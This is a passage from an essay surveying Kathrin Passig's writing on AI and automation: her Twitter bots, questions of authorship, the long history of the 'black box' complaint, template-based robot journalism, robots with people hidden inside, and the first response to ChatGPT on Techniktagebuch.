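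Passig has also run Twitter bots and other "half-automatic writing experiments" since 2009. One of them, Trottelbot ("Trottel" means idiot), was another exercise in artificial stupidity. She says Twitter shut it down. Poesiefestival lists two more from 2018, @gomringador and @wanderfelsen.

The second bot, "Wanderfelsen", posts sentences from *The Peregrine*, J. A. Baker's 1967 book about following falcons through an English winter. The sentences are machine-translated into German and appear in random order. The bot's name means something like "wandering rock", whereas the German word for a peregrine falcon is "Wanderfalke".

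### Who made the art?

In late 2019 Passig showed the bot at an event on the future of translation. She wrote afterwards in her column that some of its sentences are very beautiful, but that this is not her doing. When somebody in the audience asked what was creative about it, she said "Nothing at all", then corrected herself to "almost nothing". In her view, a person has to notice something interesting and then frame it so that others notice it too. She compared this to photography, where nature produces the beauty and people argued at first about whether recording it was art. She added that somebody also has to do the work, because having the idea is not enough.

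Passig had come across two versions of the audience's question. In one, people suspect that the human was just lazy. The other is really a statement that an algorithm has created this work by itself and that somebody will soon be unemployed. She observed that people prefer the second version while a technology is very new.

She tested both on a case that involved no computer. Amalie Markota Andersen, a Norwegian student, had become known online for pictures by her rat, Darius, some of which she sold. Journalists wrote that she had taught him to paint and that the rat was the artist. Andersen denied training him. She fixed a piece of paper, about half the size of a postcard, to a larger sheet, dipped his paws in non-toxic watercolours and let him walk around for about ten minutes, until the picture looked like something. Some photographs show Darius with a tiny easel, but he never used it.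 Passig asked who had thought of this, who chose the colours, who decided when a picture was finished and who threw away the failures.

Passig thinks outsiders tend to credit a team's whole result to whichever member seems most interesting, such as a rat or a program. She calls this a mistake, and sometimes a harmful one. She concludes that people must learn to be fair to human teams before they can be fair to teams that combine people and code.

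By that standard, her account of the bot is incomplete. Her three steps describe what she added, but a fair list of credits would also include Baker, who wrote the sentences, and the human translators whose work translation software is trained on. The steps are more useful as questions to ask about a particular work than as proof that its maker is an artist. Someone who asks a language model for a poem and posts the first result has done very little noticing, framing or work.

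### How old is the black box?

Passig's longest argument about AI began with an article she wrote in 2012 for the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* about critics of algorithms. She had suggested the title "Mummy, there are algorithms under my bed". In the article she quoted a *New York Times* report on the Netflix Prize, a competition to improve Netflix's film recommendations. One competitor, Chris Volinsky, had admitted that his team's program had become a black box, meaning that people could see its results but not understand how it reached them. More and more journalists then began to describe algorithms this way. They annoyed her, and she regretted having done the same.

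Passig wanted to find out how old the complaint about incomprehensible programs was, and she kept changing her essay's title as she found earlier sources. She first called it "30 years of the black box", after a 1987 debate in the magazine *Der Spiegel* in which two computer scientists and the moderator discussed programs that even their programmers could not understand. She changed 30 to 40 when she found a chapter on "incomprehensible programs" in a 1976 book by one of the two, Joseph Weizenbaum. Weizenbaum had quoted a 1967 text by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, so the essay appeared in *Merkur* in 2017 as *50 Jahre Black Box*. The science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem had discussed black boxes even earlier, in 1964, and Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had raised the problem in 1960. Eurozine published an English version of the essay in 2018 as *The black box is a state of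 mind*.

These authors gave different reasons why people cannot understand software:

- Wiener thought that people could probably understand any machine sooner or later, but that they might be too slow for their criticism to matter.
- Lem believed that very complex systems are unpredictable in principle.
- Minsky pointed out that programmers cannot foresee how all the parts of a program will interact, and that when several people write it together, nobody knows the whole.
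- Weizenbaum added that large systems take years to build, and that most of the original programmers have left by the time anybody uses them.

In the version published by Eurozine, Passig also discusses errors, which she considers unavoidable, and borrowed code. Even a simple program depends on far more code written by other people than by its author, so opening one black box reveals others. An occasional programmer like her understands the top layers, and professionals understand a few more. Someone who knew all the software would still have to trust the hardware without understanding it.

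Length alone is a poor measure of how impenetrable a program is. Weizenbaum's example of an impenetrable program, a simulation of the world economy called Globus, had about 10,000 lines. An average iPhone app in 2013 had five times as many, and Google's software has about two billion. Passig does not think this proves Weizenbaum wrong, since even a single line can be impenetrable. Physical equipment can have the same problem. She wrote part of the essay in St Andrews, near Scotland's largest telescope, which was over fifty years old. The telescope depended largely on one retired computer scientist who had taught himself the history of its alterations.

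### Is a trained network opaque in a new way?

Passig quotes the media theorist Felix Stalder, who wrote in 2016 that people can test self-learning algorithms by experiment but can no longer check them by logic. She calls this right "and yet not quite", because it suggests that software was easy to understand until recently.

A program Passig wrote in 2008 helps to explain what Stalder means. It told a Twitter bot which of its followers were spammers. It checked, for example, whether more than 17 of a person's last 20 tweets contained a link, and whether the person's description included words like "free" or "bargain". Each yes added a point, each no subtracted one, and anyone with three or more points counted as a spammer. According to Eurozine, Passig explains that with machine learning, a programmer still thinks of features that might matter but doesn't decide how much each one counts.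 The system starts with random settings, tries them on known examples of spam and non-spam, and adjusts them until it can tell the two apart.

Stalder is right about the difference between Passig's program and a trained network. If her program rejects a follower, people can read its rules and ask her why she chose them. A trained network may have millions of settings that nobody chose, and reading them all would not reveal a reason for any of them. Some of Passig's older evidence also supports Stalder, because Wiener was writing about machines that had learned to play draughts, and Volinsky's program combined more than 800 models fitted to data. Her argument that ordinary software was already opaque is convincing where it draws on Weizenbaum and Minsky, her main sources for it. She also gives a counterexample to the idea that learning always makes software harder to understand. A chess program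 that listed every possible game, without any machine learning, would contain about 10^120 games, and a simple trained system would be easier to follow.

Passig is also sceptical of the usual remedy of demanding that programs explain themselves. She describes software from 2016 that identified birds in photographs and gave reasons, such as that a bird was a Kentucky warbler because it was yellow with a black cheek patch. One system had recognized the bird, in a way that remained unexplained, and a second had picked a description to suit the name. The user got what looked like an explanation and no longer noticed that the real one was missing. When a chatbot is asked why it gave a certain answer, its reply is likewise generated text and may not describe how the program arrived at that answer.

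Passig prefers methods that work without full understanding. Aircraft makers have separate teams write different software for the same safety-critical task, so that two systems can outvote a third that has gone wrong. Ships used to carry at least three chronometers for the same reason. Programmers also test software from the outside, as a used-car buyer takes a test drive instead of inspecting every part. In Eurozine, she stresses that the problem's age does not make it harmless, and that the world may still end. These methods have limits with trained systems. Two networks trained on the same data may make the same mistakes, and testers can try only some of the situations a program will meet.

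### Robot hands and template text

Passig's programs and her essay brought her to events about AI. In autumn 2019 she took part in a round table on creative AI and in an evening of public conversations on the subject. Around the end of January 2019, in the fourth of her weekly columns, she reported that respectable institutions were inviting her to comment critically on robots that write newspaper articles. An image search for "robot journalism" turned up robots typing at keyboards with robot hands. She pointed out that nobody would pay for an expensive robot arm to type a text the robot already had in its head.

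She also thought little intelligence was involved. Companies had been selling automatic journalism for about ten years, covering earthquakes, share prices and junior baseball games that no reporter attends. The data analysis might generously be called AI, for example when the software worked out the course of a game from the movements of the players and the ball. But the reports were templates that people had written beforehand, and the software filled in the gaps. Voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri worked the same way. They were good at recognizing a question about the weather, but they answered it with a ready-made sentence that had spaces for the place and the temperature.

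"More is not technically possible at the moment", Passig wrote. She added that researchers were putting out proud press releases when a system managed even a hint of coherence between two sentences. She was not worried about her job for the time being, and wrote that she could always design templates if progress caught up with her.

She was right about the products on sale, but researchers were further along than she thought. In February 2019, a few weeks after the column, OpenAI presented GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short opening for several connected paragraphs. Language models now write articles, stories and computer programs on request, and companies have built them into voice assistants. Passig was more accurate in warning that letting assistants make up their own sentences would be socially risky, because an algorithm might offend customers with a swear word or a dubious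 opinion. Chatbot developers have worked hard to prevent this and do not always succeed.

She had seen a similarly confident statement fail before. In their 2012 book about the internet, she and Lobo quoted the novelist Wolfgang Herrndorf, who predicted that no computer would challenge even a strong amateur at Go in his lifetime or the hundred years after it. Herrndorf died in 2013. As Passig noted in *Merkur*, the program AlphaGo beat its first professional in 2015 and the world's top-ranked player in 2017. Her own statement was more cautious because it described only the present, but the situation changed even faster.

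Editors have since tried using a machine for the job she was joking about. The Goethe-Institut's *An AI as a columnist?* describes how the editors had ChatGPT write six pieces for their column on language. They found the first test astonishingly good and judged that it met their expectations of a successful column, though they were assessing their own experiment. They still chose the theme for the series and worked out what they had to do to bring the pieces up to standard. But ChatGPT wrote the sentences, whereas in Passig's column the people who made the templates still had to write them.

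By the summer of 2020, Passig was treating the technology's limits as a nuisance. She wrote for a Cologne congress on automatic storytelling that she would like to outsource even more of the work of thinking things up and writing, if only that were finally possible. OpenAI released GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, that June.

### People inside the machine

In another column Passig explained why it is hard to spot a fake. The Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing machine from 1769 with a person hidden inside, seems an obvious fraud today because everybody knows how long it took to build a real chess computer. Audiences at the time did not know this, and they may have heard of Jacques de Vaucanson's mechanical duck, which really could quack and drink, although its droppings were breadcrumbs dyed green.

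People are no harder to fool now. Nox, a robot that flirts and quotes from films at German trade fairs and town festivals, has a person inside. Passig found the advertisement for the job, which requires applicants to be between 180 and 189 centimetres tall, be very fit and have a driving licence.

Passig treated Nox's height as a warning sign. Early robots had to be big to hold their hardware, but most newer ones at trade fairs were about the size of children. She also advised checking whether a human arm would fit inside the shoulders and elbows. Another reason for suspicion was if nobody could buy the robot or there were hardly any videos of it. Real robots, she said, were usually boxes, at most with wheels underneath, and anything that looked human was very probably nonsense or a publicity stunt. This last rule is out of date, because several companies now sell human-shaped robots, but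 checking whether a robot is on sale is still good advice.

Passig thought that even real robots at such events did little more than wave, act out a prepared dialogue and shake hands with Angela Merkel, then the German chancellor. In a column on things made to be seen, she suggested that the robots were useful mainly to journalists, who needed something to photograph for an article about AI.

She was much friendlier to Pl@ntNet, an app that recognizes plants in photographs and does not resemble a person. Its makers said that the right name was among the first five suggestions for 93 per cent of pictures. Passig was amused by how little sympathy people had for the software. They photographed a pumpkin in the shade behind a sunlit, flowered tablecloth, or a street full of cars with a blurred tomato plant at the edge, and expected it to know which plant they meant. She imagined that schools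 might one day teach empathy with algorithms, or that image recognition would improve enough to ignore the tablecloth. The second has largely happened, since people can now send a chatbot a photograph and ask about the plant at the edge.

### AI as whatever does not work yet

Near the end of 2019, Passig came up with the definition that artificial intelligence is always whatever is not quite possible yet. She then discovered that others had said the same thing 40 or 50 years earlier. The computer scientist Larry Tesler had said that intelligence is whatever machines cannot yet do, and Douglas Hofstadter made the idea known in his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). Hofstadter's list of AI research areas included reading print in different typefaces, understanding the spoken numbers from one to ten, and playing noughts and crosses. Hardly anyone would call these intelligence now. Journalists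 used the term even more loosely. In 1982 *Der Spiegel* attributed artificial intelligence to a bank card because its chip "knew" the account number and could store 180 transactions.

Passig drew two conclusions from Tesler's theorem. The first is that whatever looks like AI today will soon become invisible or seem like trivial calculation. Chess was a milestone of AI until the computer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and since then people have said that winning at chess only takes enough computing power. The second is that, if AI is by definition what does not exist yet, many products sold as AI must still have people hidden inside them. Several AI start-ups had recently attracted attention for this. Sometimes a thing already works and still counts as AI for a brief moment, which she compared to milk boiling over because you miss it if you look away for a minute.

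With language models, the moment has lasted for years. They plainly work, and almost everybody still calls them AI. That could change, as it did with chess. The second conclusion does not strictly follow from the theorem, because a product that falls short of AI may contain ordinary software and no hidden people. The start-ups are better evidence for that conclusion than the definition is. They give buyers a good reason to ask who is doing the work, but they do not show that the technology is usually a sham.

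### After ChatGPT

According to Drösser's *Was macht KI mit unserer Sprache?* (2024), OpenAI presented ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The most recent collection of columns that Passig lists covers 2022, so only the last few weeks it covers fall after the launch.

Techniktagebuch reacted quickly, with a preface signed by ChatGPT in February 2023, which Aydın and colleagues reprint. It promises exciting projects, helpful tips and inspiring success stories, covering everything from the basics of electronics to the latest trends in IT. That description would suit almost any technology blog better than Techniktagebuch, which writes about things like robot vacuum cleaners with unpronounceable names. Somebody left the text unchanged and added unsigned footnotes. Where ChatGPT writes that the blog accompanies people all over the world, the footnote is "na-ja" ("well"), and the one on the basics of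 electronics is "Phasenprüfer!" ("mains tester!"). As with the *Peregrine* bot, the program wrote the sentences and the humour came from how they were presented. Passig's own preface for the tenth anniversary, a year later, did not mention AI.

The works named here contain no statement by Passig from after November 2022 on how she uses language models, whether they have changed her mind, the risks of AI, jobs, copyright or regulation. She may well have commented on these subjects elsewhere. Her 2019 columns are no substitute, because the writing machines they describe could only fill in gaps in other people's sentences.
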